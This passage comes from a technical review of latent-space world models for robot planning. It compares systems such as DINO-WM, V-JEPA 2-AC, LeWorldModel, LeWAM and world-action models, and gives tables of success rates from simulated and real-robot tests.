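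Terver and colleagues combined the best choices into one model for the simulated tasks and a larger one for Droid. They also tested the Droid model, without further training, on simple tasks in Robocasa, a simulated kitchen. The table shows the average success rates, including those of V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot model Assran and colleagues built on V-JEPA 2, where it was tested.

| Task | DINO-WM | V-JEPA 2-AC | Terver and colleagues' model |
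|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 81.6 | – | 83.9 |
| Wall | 64.1 | – | 78.8 |
| Push-T | 66.0 | – | 70.2 |
| Meta-World reach | 44.8 | – | 58.2 |
| Meta-World reach around a wall | 35.1 | – | 41.6 |
| Robocasa reach | 19.1 | 16.2 | 25.4 |
| Robocasa place | 21.7 | 33.1 | 30.7 |
| Droid (score, not success rate) | 39.4 | 42.9 | 48.2 |

The Droid score measures how closely the planned movements match those in 16 videos of a real arm, and no robot carried out the plans. The gains on Wall and Droid are much larger than the noise. On Push-T the gain is 4.2 points, but DINO-WM's results typically varied by 4.7 points between training runs and epochs, so that gain is doubtful.

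The ranking also depends on the planner. All the figures in the table come from the cross-entropy method with squared distance. When Terver and colleagues planned by following the gradient of the distance instead, DINO-WM reached 62.2% on Meta-World reach and 50.0% on the version with a wall, both higher than their own model achieved with any planner. On the Wall task, replacing squared distance with absolute distance cut their model's success from 78.8% to 46.7%, a much larger drop than the 14.7-point gap between the two models.

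### Accurate predictions and failed plans

Terver and colleagues stress that accurate rollouts don't guarantee good plans, and their best example came from a bug they found in the code behind Assran and colleagues' published results. The code computed the rollout part of V-JEPA 2-AC's loss incorrectly. When the predictor received its own earlier output, the code trained it to repeat that output instead of predicting the next moment. Terver and colleagues fixed the error and retrained the model.

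The published version scored much lower than the corrected one in planning, yet its predictions looked about as good when decoded into pictures. It also seemed to pass a simple test in which the arm either lifts a cup with its gripper closed or moves up with its gripper open. Anyone comparing only the predicted pictures would have thought the two versions equally useful.

Grasping in Meta-World shows how this can happen. Given a recorded series of 90 movements, the model predicted quite accurately how an arm picked an object out of a bin. But when the planner searched for its own actions, it chose a plan whose predicted images showed the object in the gripper, while in the simulator the arm moved to the target without it. Recorded actions resemble the training data, whereas a search can try any actions and exploit the model's errors, as Ha and Schmidhuber's game-playing controller did.

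Better prediction still tends to go with better planning, though more closely on some tasks than on others. Terver and colleagues compared prediction error with planning success over the course of training. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if lower error always went with higher success, was 0.86 on Push-T, 0.81 on Wall, 0.57 on Maze and 0.47 on Meta-World.

### LeWorldModel and its successors

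LeWorldModel aims to speed up planning, which is slow in DINO-WM because its representation is large. Two later systems keep LeWorldModel's design but drop SIGReg. Delta-JEPA tries to fix representations that barely respond to actions. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses representations that lose the physical state of the scene.

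The table separates results from two sets of tests. Liu and colleagues followed Maes and colleagues' procedure and reused their figures for the first three rows. Zhang and colleagues, who made Delta-JEPA, retrained the older systems themselves.

| System | Tests | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Maes | 100 | 79 | 74 | 86 |
| PLDM | Maes | 97 | 78 | 78 | 65 |
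| LeWorldModel | Maes | 87 | 86 | 96 | 74 |
| Action recovery only | Liu | 94 | 63 | 83 | 85 |
| Action recovery and physical state | Liu | 100 | 85 | 98 | 87 |
| PLDM | Zhang | 93.7 | 64.3 | 76.1 | 57.3 |
| LeWorldModel | Zhang | 74.9 | 79.9 | 84.5 | 64.1 |
| Delta-JEPA | Zhang | 100 | 81.3 | 89.1 | 79.3 |

In Maes and colleagues' tests, LeWorldModel did best on Push-T, beating even a version of DINO-WM that also received the agent's measured position. On the cube task, DINO-WM was 12 points ahead. But when both systems had the same amount of computation for planning, LeWorldModel was well ahead on both tasks, because each of its predictions takes much less computation.

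LeWorldModel did worst on Two-Room, the simplest task. Maes and colleagues suggest that SIGReg is the cause, because it pushes the embeddings to spread evenly across all 192 dimensions, while the dot's position in the room has only two coordinates. They also found that probes read this position equally well from LeWorldModel and PLDM, although PLDM planned better. LeWorldModel's weakness therefore lay in the predictor or the planning.

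Zhang and colleagues tested how actions affect the predictor's output. For each of 512 starting points in Two-Room, they changed only the last action. With Delta-JEPA, each action shifted the prediction in a distinct direction, and larger actions generally shifted it further. With LeWorldModel, the average shifts for different actions were all close to zero and overlapped.

This supports their diagnosis, but less strongly than it may seem. LeWorldModel still succeeded in three quarters of their Two-Room attempts, which would be hard if its predictions ignored actions. The average could also be close to zero if the same action shifted the prediction in different directions from different starting points and the shifts cancelled out.

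An experiment on Reacher suggests that the recovery target has to match the task. Delta-JEPA's usual target, the agent's action, gave 81.3% success. Success was 80.5% when Zhang and colleagues had the model recover the change in joint angles, but 64.9% when it recovered the fingertip's movement. A likely reason is that the task requires the right joint angles, and a two-part arm can put its fingertip in the same place with its elbow bent either way.

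Liu and colleagues go beyond recovering actions by adding a network during training that must also recover the measured physical state, such as positions and velocities, from two consecutive representations. This raised success from 63% to 85% on Reacher and from 83% to 98% on Push-T, but by only two points on the cube task. A simulator provides the exact position of every object, but on a real table someone would have to measure the positions, at least for the training recordings. Planning itself needs only the camera.

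### How far to trust the rankings

Some of the differences in the table are too small to be meaningful. Liu and colleagues tested each of three training runs on the same 50 problems. If a system's true success rate is 85%, its score on 50 random problems will typically be off by about 5 points. Their one-point lead over DINO-WM on the cube task could easily be chance, but the 22-point gain on Reacher is hard to explain that way.

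Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. LeWorldModel reached 96% on Push-T in Maes and colleagues' tests but 84.5% when Zhang and colleagues retrained it, below Delta-JEPA's 89.1% in the same tests. The retrained LeWorldModel scored 6 to 12 points lower on all four tasks. DINO-WM's success rate on Push-T was 66% in Terver and colleagues' tests, 74% in Maes and colleagues' and 91.3% in Nam and colleagues' tests of C-JEPA.

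The papers differ in training time, inputs and planner settings. Maes and colleagues trained for 10 passes through the data, and Zhang and colleagues for 50. Terver and colleagues report that success depends heavily on the planner's settings, even with the same world model. A comparison within one paper, with the same data and planner for every system, is much better evidence than a record score.

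### Distance and the number of steps

These planners need an estimate of how many steps remain, but they score plans by latent distance, which can be very different. Suppose an agent and its goal are directly opposite each other, each 1 m from a wall that separates them, and the only door is 5 m further along the wall. The straight-line distance is 2 m, but the route through the door is about 10.2 m, or 11 steps of up to 1 m.

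If the planner looks five steps ahead, it compares plans like these:

| Plan | Squared distance to the goal at the end |
|---|---|
| Stand still | 4 |
| Walk into the wall | 1 |
| Walk towards the door | 25 |

The agent walks into the wall. Replanning from a new image doesn't help, because every search gives the same answer. The representation (the agent's true position) and the predictions are both perfect here, so the scoring causes the failure.

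On Terver and colleagues' Wall task, planners that followed the gradient of the latent distance to the goal succeeded in at most about 1% of attempts. Some runs went into the wall beside the door, as some runs with better planners also did. Others started near the edge of the picture and got stuck at the border, at a local minimum of the latent distance. There is no door or obstacle there, so latent distance can mislead a planner even where straight-line distance in the room would not. On the Meta-World reaching tasks, where moving directly towards the goal usually works, the same planners did well.

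A longer plan would solve the example, because an 11-step plan can end at the goal and score zero. But longer plans are harder to find. In Terver and colleagues' two-dimensional tasks, a plan of 30 moves consists of 60 numbers, and Maes and colleagues warn that the cross-entropy method struggles as that number grows. Prediction errors also build up over longer rollouts. Maes and colleagues name short planning horizons as a limitation of LeWorldModel.

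Another remedy is to learn the number of steps directly. Let $N(s,g)$ be the smallest number of steps from situation $s$ to goal $g$, and $s'$ the situation after action $a$. Then

$$N(s,g) = 1 + \min_a N(s',g)$$

In the example, $N$ starts at 11. It stays at 11 if the agent walks into the wall and falls to 10 if the agent steps towards the door, so a planner that looks only one step ahead would choose correctly. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning estimates this kind of quantity from recordings, and the quantity is close to the "critic" in LeCun's proposal. The estimate is hard to learn because it must be right for every pair of situation and goal, including pairs that no recording connects.

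### Straighter paths and curved spaces

Some researchers try to make latent distance match the number of steps. If a smooth movement traced a straight line in latent space at constant speed, the distance between two points on the line would be proportional to the number of steps between them. Researchers measure a path's "temporal straightness" by the cosine similarity between consecutive changes in the representation, which falls to −1 when the path reverses. LeWorldModel's paths on Push-T became straighter during training, although its loss has no term for straightness.

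Liu and colleagues found that straightness is a poor guide to planning. On the cube task, LeWorldModel had the straightest paths, averaging 0.69 against 0.55 for their own model, but it succeeded in 74% of attempts, compared with 87% for theirs.

The average can be high even when a path reverses. A path of ten equal steps, five forward and five straight back, ends where it began, so the latent distance between its ends is zero. But eight of the nine comparisons between consecutive steps give 1 and only the reversal gives −1, so the average is 0.78. LeWorldModel's paths showed this pattern, with long aligned stretches and a few near-reversals. They also used fewer dimensions, with 17 directions on average accounting for 95% of the movement, compared with about 33 in Liu and colleagues' model.

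Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *GeoWorld*, change the way of measuring distance instead. They map V-JEPA 2's representations into a hyperbolic space, in which distances grow rapidly towards the edge of a ball:

$$d(x,y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}\,\mathrm{arcosh}\!\left(1 + \frac{2c\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{(1-c\lVert x\rVert^2)(1-c\lVert y\rVert^2)}\right)$$

The number $c$ sets the curvature. Hyperbolic space suits branching structures, like a tree of tasks and subtasks. If $c=1$ and two points lie at right angles to each other, each 0.9 from the centre, the direct route between them is 88% as long as the route through the centre, compared with 71% in ordinary space. Going from one branch to another is therefore nearly as far as going back through the trunk.

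GeoWorld's tests used instructional videos, not simulators. The system receives the start and the goal and must name the actions between them, such as removing an old memory chip and installing a new one. An answer succeeds only if every action is correct and in the right order. The table gives success rates on CrossTask, a collection of 4,700 such videos, when short clips show the start and goal.

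| Actions in the plan | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 50.2 | 35.0 | 23.2 | 16.9 |
| GeoWorld | 51.7 | 37.0 | 24.8 | 18.3 |

GeoWorld's success rate is one or two points higher throughout, but it falls almost as fast. With either system, each added action reduces the success rate by roughly 30% of its previous value. Part of this decline is unavoidable, since a longer answer contains more actions that could be wrong.

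GeoWorld's training also includes a penalty meant to keep long rollouts consistent. It would apply when the distance between predicted points two steps apart exceeds the sum of the distances covered by those steps. As written, the penalty never applies, because hyperbolic distance always satisfies the triangle inequality. Any gain must therefore come from the curved space or the rest of the training.

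Every distance of this kind, flat or curved, is also the same from $x$ to $y$ as from $y$ to $x$, but the number of steps often differs. An agent can knock a glass off a table in one step, but can't restore it in any number of steps.

### Planning on two levels

The wall example becomes easy if the planner aims for the door first, because each step to the door, and then from the door to the goal, reduces the distance to the current target. Planning on two levels uses this idea. An upper level chooses intermediate goals with a coarse model that predicts far ahead, and a lower level reaches each one with the usual short search. LeCun's proposed stack of models works this way, and Maes and colleagues also suggest a hierarchy as the remedy for short horizons.

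The upper level then has to solve the hard part of the problem, which is identifying the door as a step on the way to the goal. If it picks intermediate goals by their distance to the final goal in the same latent space, it will again choose the spot beside the wall. It needs either a representation in which the door is closer to the goal than that spot is, or a model that skips over many small steps and predicts directly that the agent can get from the door to the other side.

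Some experiments supply the intermediate goals, as Alrasheed and colleagues did with images from an expert's demonstration. Their results show that short-range planning works when these goals are given, but not that the system could have found them itself.

### What the simulated worlds leave out

Simulators are good for controlled comparisons. Terver and colleagues could change one component, keep the rest fixed and run 96 attempts after every pass through the data, which would be impractical with a real arm. However, the tasks lack several features that the argument for discarding detail depends on.

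The simulators in these experiments contain almost no irrelevant detail. Push-T has a plain background that is the same in every recording, so an encoder has no leaves or passers-by to ignore, and a pixel model would waste little capacity on such details. Success there is therefore weak evidence that an encoder can avoid favouring static backgrounds.

These simulators are also deterministic, so an action always has the same result. Terver and colleagues acknowledge that this protects their predictors from averaging several possible futures. DINO-WM usually failed in Hu and colleagues' room with randomly blocked doors, which shows how much randomness can matter.

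Another advantage is that the training data can cover most of the environment. In a two-room simulator, 10,000 training runs include nearly every position a planner could choose. Performance in Terver and colleagues' tests rose with the amount of data on every simulated task. A kitchen is harder to cover because it has far more possible situations than a room with a dot in it.

Although simulated, Terver and colleagues' Robocasa tests give some idea of what happens when training and test conditions differ. The model had learned from real recordings of the same type of arm. They had to match the gripper and set the simulated camera to roughly the angle of the real one, because otherwise the model couldn't predict a sequence of actions well. Even then, on the reaching task, its predictions always showed the scene shifted to the left. It brought the gripper to within about 5 cm of the object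 in only a quarter of attempts, and it rarely picked anything up, because a small error in the gripper's position is enough to miss a small object.

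## Comparisons with predicting pixels and with not predicting at all

Most of the planners covered so far use models that don't predict pixels. Their results alone can't show whether leaving out pixels helped, or whether the agents needed to predict when acting. Researchers have tested these two questions separately, using similar models that do predict pixels and agents that use prediction to learn but not to act.

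### Making a pixel model's representations easy to predict

Most video world models predict in a latent space. An autoencoder compresses each frame, another network predicts the compressed version of the next frame, and a decoder turns that prediction into a picture. The autoencoder usually learns only to reconstruct frames, so nothing in its training encourages representations that are easy to predict. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) tested the effect of training for both reconstruction and predictability.

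They began with artificial data in which each observation is a list of 102 numbers. Two of the numbers are a signal that moves by a known action at each step, and the other 100 are noise, redrawn every time. An encoder compressed the list to 100 numbers and learned from a mixture of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{temp}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction error. The temporal term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{temp}}$ was a contrastive loss, which rewards the encoder when a predictor can pick out the true next representation from a set of others. With reconstruction alone, the representation was no easier to predict than the raw observation. With the temporal term alone, the encoder kept the signal and lost nearly everything else. With equal weights on the two terms, it reconstructed the observation nearly as well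 as with reconstruction alone, and the error in predicting the next representation was almost 50 times lower.

A representation good enough for reconstruction must contain the noise, which nobody can predict. Its relative prediction error can still be low, probably because the encoder stores the noise at a small scale. Scardecchia and Yang divide each error by the variance of the prediction target. Suppose the encoder gives the two signal numbers a variance of 49 each and 98 noise numbers a variance of 0.02 each. The noise then makes up 2% of the total variance, so the best possible relative error is 2%, compared with 98% if all 100 numbers had the same variance. The decoder can recover the noise by magnifying it. A planner that measures straight-line distance might also benefit, since the noise would hardly affect the distance, but Scardecchia and Yang did no planning with these models.

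They then used Bridge V2, a collection of robot-arm videos. They fine-tuned an existing image autoencoder in several ways, stopped each version when it reached the same reconstruction quality, and trained the same diffusion model on each one's frozen representations. Adding latent prediction to the autoencoder's training cut the pixel error of the generated video by 3% on familiar kinds of video, 14% on videos from other robot setups, and 22.5% when the generator had only two denoising steps per prediction. An extra loss term for predicting the next frame's pixels barely helped. But the autoencoder with latent prediction needed about 35 times as many training updates to reconstruct equally well.

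Scardecchia and Yang gave the decoder an earlier frame along with the representation. The table and the wall look the same in both frames, so the representation needs to carry only what has changed. This lowered the reconstruction error by 17% to 25% at every setting of $\lambda$.

In the final comparison, every version received the same amount of training. The first two columns of numbers in the table give pixel errors, where lower is better. The other columns give the correlation between robot policies' success rates in videos generated with ten or two denoising steps and their success rates on a real robot. A language model that accepts video judged whether the attempts in the generated videos succeeded.

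| Autoencoder training | Error, other robot setups | Error, end of long rollouts | Correlation, 10 steps | Correlation, 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 36.2 | 47.9 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| + earlier frame for the decoder | 31.5 | 44.6 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| + earlier frame and inverse dynamics | 27.9 | 39.4 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| + earlier frame and latent prediction | 27.5 | 39.1 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

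Just over half of the improvement on other robot setups came from the change to the decoder, and the rest from latent prediction. The better agreement with real trials came only from the temporal terms. With ten denoising steps, the differences in correlation are within the margin of error, since each figure comes from one training run, but with two steps the gap is large. With latent prediction, the world model matched the baseline's final score on a perceptual measure of image similarity 7.6 times sooner, which is the headline speed-up, but it matched the baseline's final pixel error only 1.2 times sooner.

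These results make it seem less necessary to choose between the two camps. LeCun's claim that a model should predict in a space shaped for prediction holds up even in a model that reconstructs every frame. His further claim, that the encoder should discard unpredictable detail, doesn't follow. Reconstruction also protects the encoder from collapse and would make it keep details like Pendharkar's random traffic light, which latent prediction dropped. However, the robot-video experiments included no version trained without reconstruction, so they don't show whether keeping such detail has a downside.

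### Dreamer with and without its decoder

Hafner's Dreamer agents allow a more direct test because they predict in latent space and use the decoder only during training. When Hafner's team compared reconstruction with alternatives for the first version, in 2020, reconstruction worked best on most of the simulated control tasks, a contrastive loss solved about half of them, and predicting rewards alone was not enough. For the third version, published in *Nature* in 2025, the team stopped either the reconstruction loss or the reward and value losses from shaping the representation. Removing the reconstruction signal reduced performance more.

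Those simulators have clean backgrounds, the case in which the theory of Van Assel and colleagues favours reconstruction. Fei Deng and colleagues tested the opposite case in 2022 with DreamerPro, which drops the decoder and matches representations to a learned set of prototypes. On the standard tasks it did about as well as Dreamer. With distracting backgrounds, where Dreamer often fails, it still performed well and did better than earlier agents that used contrastive losses. So the decoder seems to help when most of the picture matters and to hurt otherwise.

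Dreamer 4 keeps reconstruction but makes it a separate training stage. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first train an autoencoder to reproduce video frames from a compressed code, with up to 90% of the patches hidden. They then freeze it and train a second network to predict the codes, given the player's actions. Finally, they train a policy by reinforcement learning on rollouts inside this model. Scardecchia and Yang point out that earlier Dreamers trained the encoder together with the predictor, which made the codes easier to predict, and that Dreamer 4 gives this up.

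Hafner and his co-authors tested Dreamer 4 on collecting diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It was the first agent to do this after learning only from recordings of the game, and it used a hundredth of the data of an earlier OpenAI agent. It found diamonds in fewer than 1% of its attempts. The result is still good evidence that a model trained on pixels can support learning over very long tasks, but the finished agent doesn't compare rollouts as it plays.

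### Generated video as a simulator

A model that outputs pictures can replace a simulator if the events in the pictures are physically correct. Video generators did poorly in tests of this published in 2025. Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed real events such as collisions and spills, and had video generators continue the clips. The best model scored about 30% on a scale where 100% means that a model matches reality as closely as two takes of the same event match each other. Models that made more realistic-looking video did not reliably get the physics right. Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained generators on videos of simulated balls that moved and collided. The models were accurate for speeds like those in training, but outside that range the balls they generated drifted back towards the training speeds.

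The generators in these tests are now old, and newer ones make fewer obvious mistakes, but the structural problem has changed less. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 works on world models and compared them with ordinary simulators. Of the 163 works that built a system, only 6 let another program look up the state of objects or physical parameters while the system ran. A program can read an object's exact position from a physics engine at any moment, but a generated video contains only a picture of the object. The survey also describes these models as sampling from the visual patterns in their training data rather than solving for what physics requires, which would explain Kang's drifting balls.

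A video generator with imperfect physics may still be good enough for ranking robot policies. In December 2025, Google's Gemini Robotics team reported using the company's video generator, Veo, to test eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot. The team found that the generated tests predicted which versions would do better in more than 1,600 real trials, including when it edited the starting images to add new objects or backgrounds. It also used the system to look for unsafe behaviour.

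Ranking eight versions of one policy is easier than predicting how often each will succeed, because errors that affect all the versions equally cancel out. Ranking them is still useful, and a JEPA can't easily do it because the policy under test needs images. JEPAs may have the advantage in choosing actions, since V-JEPA 2-AC planned much faster on a real robot arm than a planner built on the video generator Cosmos.

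### What search adds to MuZero

Some experiments remove prediction when the program acts. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, chooses a move by trying sequences of moves in its learned model and extending the promising ones. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2021), Jessica Hamrick and colleagues at DeepMind switched this search on and off at different stages, in simulated control tasks, Atari games and Go on a small board.

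Search helped most during learning, by giving the policy better moves to imitate and producing better games to learn from. Searching again at test time added comparatively little. Shallow, simple search did as well as more elaborate search, except in the tasks that required the most reasoning. Search alone also didn't make the agents handle new situations well.

MuZero practises one game many times, so its policy can absorb nearly everything the search finds. LeCun's case for planning concerns tasks the system hasn't practised, so the finding on new situations is a bigger problem for him. That finding may be partly because MuZero's model learned from the same experience as its policy, and so contained no more information about unfamiliar situations. This resembles Lazaric's objection that a world model trained on limited data fails once the search goes beyond that data. A model pretrained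 on a lot of other video might do better.

### Policies that skip the imagined future

Robotics researchers have run a similar test on world-action models, which learn to predict both future video and the robot's actions. Most start from a video generator trained on internet video. One common recipe, as Majumdar describes it in *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, is to generate a video of the task succeeding and then infer which actions would produce it. With $o$ for the current frame and the instruction, $v$ for the future video and $a$ for the actions, this amounts to

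$$p(a \mid o) = \int p(v \mid o)\; p(a \mid o, v)\; dv$$

The model computes $v$ from $o$, so the imagined video contains no information about the scene that the current frame lacks. A direct policy could in principle learn the left-hand side and produce the same actions. If imagining helps, it must be because the two steps on the right are easier to learn than the left-hand side. Video prediction can be trained on internet-scale data, and inferring an action from the scene before and after it depends much less on the task.

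*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model needs to generate future video before choosing actions. Its model, also called Fast-WAM, learns to predict video during training, but its action network receives only features of the current frame. At test time, the model produces actions without generating video. The paper compares it with two versions that generate future video and one that never trained on video prediction. The table gives success rates on two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, RoboTwin (two-armed robots) and LIBERO.

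| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Generates the future, then actions | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| Generates the future and actions together | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| Skips the future (Fast-WAM) | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Skips the future, never trained on video prediction | 83.8 | 93.5 |

Fast-WAM, which does not generate future video before acting, performed almost as well as a version that does, but removing video prediction from training lowered its score on RoboTwin by 8 points. The same pattern held for a real robot folding towels, where the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds per decision, compared with 810 for the version that generated the video first. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the main value of video prediction may be in training, similar to what Hamrick and colleagues had found for search.

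But Fast-WAM's simulated tests closely matched its training data. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) kept the same video generator and training recipe but made the tests harder by changing the camera angle, lighting and layout, cutting the demonstrations to ten per task, or holding back whole groups of tasks from training. They also built Simple-WAM, a compromise that runs the video network just once. The table gives success rates on LIBERO tasks.

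| Test | Generates the future | Skips the future | One pass (Simple-WAM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as training | 97.8 | 96.9 | – |
| Changed surroundings or instructions | 67.7 | 53.8 | 79.5 |
| Ten demonstrations per task | 97.0 | 88.5 | 97.2 |
| New tasks | 6.3 | 2.1 | 10.1 |
| New tasks, after training on video of them without action labels | 69.9 | 5.9 | 73.6 |
| Milliseconds per decision | 287 | 62 | 75 |

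The biggest gap is on new tasks that the models had seen only in video. The version that doesn't predict the future was trained on the same videos but hardly benefited, probably because its action network takes no input from the part of the model that learned from them. The versions that do predict can generate what the finished task should look like and then find actions to match.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the model didn't need to finish its prediction. When they stopped the generator after the first of its ten denoising steps, the action network still did about as well as after all ten. The input for the future frames is pure noise at that first step, so the benefit comes from the features the video network computes as it begins to denoise, not from a picture of the future. The noise matters because the network learned to start from it. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the noise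 with zeros, success on new tasks in one part of LIBERO fell from 97% to 10%.

Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, found an even larger gap with more varied data. They trained on Droid and tested on three simulated tasks in unfamiliar scenes. Their version of Fast-WAM succeeded in 9.2% of trials, while the model that generated the future succeeded in 96.7%. On a real robot, the figures were 13.3% and 80%. In one real-robot task, Fast-WAM usually put at least one block in the bowl but never all three, and it sometimes handled objects unrelated to the instruction.

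Kapoor and colleagues also explain why a single pass may be harder to train on varied data. Each noise sample leads to a different future. If a recording shows the gripper approaching a mug from the left, but the noise drawn during training leads to a future in which it approaches from the right, the network learns to connect that future with the wrong actions. To avoid this, iWAM learns to run the generator in both directions. During training it works backwards from the recorded future to the noise that would have produced it, and computes its features from that noise. At test time it draws noise at random and runs the video network once.

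iWAM succeeded in 93.3% of the simulated trials. On the real robot, a version with a faster action network reached 85%, compared with 80% for full generation, which is only three more successes in 60 trials. On a modified version of LIBERO, matching the noise to the recording made no clear difference, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues. On Droid, the model trained with unmatched noise reproduced the recorded actions much less accurately.

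So the conclusion of Yuan and colleagues holds for familiar tasks, and the predicted future becomes useful when the scene or task is new. But none of these systems plans in the sense used in the earlier sections. Each predicts a future in which the task goes well and derives its actions from that prediction. It doesn't predict the results of other actions, so it cannot detect when one of them would work better.

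### A policy built on latent prediction

The same approach works without a video generator. *V-JEPA Policy* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder and trains a new predictor to forecast the representation of future frames from the current ones and an instruction. An action network takes as input the predictor's intermediate features after a single pass. The whole system has 0.9 billion weights and succeeded in 79.3% of trials on the LIBERO tasks with changed surroundings or instructions. Simple-WAM, which like Fast-WAM has 6 billion weights, succeeded in 79.5% of trials on the same tasks, although the two teams trained their systems differently.

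Zhang and colleagues also swapped the encoder and kept everything else fixed. V-JEPA 2.1 outperformed both DINO-type image encoders and the autoencoder of a video generator, and its lead grew when test conditions differed from training. This is the fairest comparison so far between latent prediction and reconstruction as a basis for robot control, though the encoders differ in their training data.

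The clearest result comes from Zhang and colleagues, who first trained the predictor alone on Droid videos with written instructions but no action labels, and then trained the full system as before. The success rate under changed conditions rose from 79.3% to 91.5%. Using more computation on the original demonstrations instead raised it only to 81.6%. On two tasks with a real two-armed robot, the average success rate rose from 45% to 80%.

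This comparison is strong evidence that learning by prediction helps, because the extra videos couldn't have directly taught the system anything about actions. It doesn't show how much predicting before acting helps, since both versions run the predictor before every decision.

### Acting directly or planning with the same model

*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder from scratch, as in LeWorldModel, and uses SIGReg to prevent collapse. The model has about 17 million weights and two linked branches. One predicts the next representation from the recorded actions, and the other learns a policy that proposes actions, given the goal image and the number of steps remaining.

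The policy can act alone. To plan instead, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It samples several action sequences from the policy, using the predictor to work out the situation after each stage.
2. It adjusts each sequence by following the gradient of the distance to the goal, with a penalty for moving far from the policy's proposal.
3. It picks the sequence whose predicted end is closest to the goal, executes the first five actions and starts again.

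On tasks that involve contact between objects, planning with LeWAM succeeded in 89.7% of attempts, compared with 28.6% for LeWorldModel planning by the cross-entropy method. LeWAM also planned about 32 times faster. In one task, where two arms must pass an object between them, LeWAM succeeded in 83.3% of attempts and LeWorldModel in 2.8%, about the same as random movements (2.7%).

Most of this improvement probably comes from the policy. Fu and colleagues tested LeWAM with and without planning on four tasks. Scene involves a cube, a drawer, a window and buttons, and Puzzle requires pressing buttons in the right combination.

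| Task | Policy alone | Policy and planning |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| Cube | 100 | 100 |
| Scene | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| Puzzle | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Average | 86.7 | 91.5 |

Planning added about five points on average, nearly all of it on Push-T and Scene. On Push-T, it removed most of the remaining failures. It made no difference on Puzzle, even though thinking ahead might seem most valuable there. Planning on Puzzle can only refine the policy's proposals, and if none of them presses the right button, small adjustments to the arm's movement won't help.

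In the reverse test, Fu and colleagues removed the policy, so the cross-entropy method had to search with LeWAM's predictor alone. It succeeded 86.0% of the time on the cube task, compared with 63.8% for LeWorldModel. On Push-T it did worse than LeWorldModel, at 84.0% against 92.4%. Learning to predict actions therefore improved the representation for some tasks, but good proposals seem to matter more. They also keep the search close to actions the training data covers, where the predictor is more reliable.

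The comparison with LeWorldModel favours LeWAM in some ways. LeWAM's policy receives the number of steps left, which can't be inferred from distance in latent space. For several tasks the recordings contain only successful demonstrations. These suit a policy that imitates them, but they give a predictor little information about the results of actions that fail, and a random search will try many of those.

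Fu and colleagues also found that the usual cube test checked only whether the cube was near its target. Since many goals were close to the starting position, a robot that did nothing passed 42.7% of the time. When they also checked the gripper's position, this fell to 2.7%. Earlier cube scores, including those for DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, therefore overstate what the planners could do.

LeWAM stayed ahead on longer tasks, but both systems got much worse. With the goal 25 steps away, LeWAM averaged about 88% on the same four tasks and LeWorldModel about 56%. With the goal 100 steps away, the averages were 46.2% and 10.9%, and LeWAM's results ranged from 82% on the cube task to 3.3% on Puzzle. Like Maes and colleagues, Fu and colleagues suggest adding a higher level of planning.

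Results from a different model with the same name give some support for combining a policy with planning. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) reports that searching over the noise from which the policy generates its actions improved average success, but the search was slow.

Fu and colleagues also trained LeWAM on a real robot arm, but there it acted directly from its policy, without a goal image or planning. It succeeded in 30 of 90 trials across three tasks, compared with 35 for a standard imitation-learning policy and 26 for a much larger pretrained robot model. LeWAM's gains from planning have so far been measured only in simulators.

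## Trials on real robots and use in deployed systems

Trials on real robots are slow because objects slip and a person has to reset the table after every attempt. Researchers at Meta have tested two systems, V-JEPA 2-AC and the much larger RoboJEPA, that choose a real arm's actions by comparing predicted representations with a goal. Companies mostly deploy or sell world models for other purposes.

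### V-JEPA 2-AC in two new laboratories

Assran and colleagues ran V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in its training recordings, which total less than 62 hours. They collected no new recordings there and used no rewards. The system's only view of the table came from one low-resolution camera, and it had no measurement of the camera's position relative to the arm.

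The easiest task was to move the gripper to the position shown in a goal image. In three such tests, the gripper got within 4 cm of its target, and every move brought it closer. For one of these tests, Assran and colleagues scored a range of possible first moves. The best-scoring move was in the right direction but only about half the correct length. Since the planner takes a new picture after each move, this kind of error slows the robot more than it reduces accuracy.

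The harder tasks involved a cup or a box. Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo, a 2024 policy that maps camera and goal images directly to actions. Octo had already been trained on more than a million robot recordings, and they trained it further on the whole Droid collection. They trained V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor on 23,000 Droid recordings. Each success rate in the table covers 20 trials, ten per laboratory.

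| Task | Octo (%) | V-JEPA 2-AC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 15 | 75 |
| Move a box already in the gripper | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10 | 65 |

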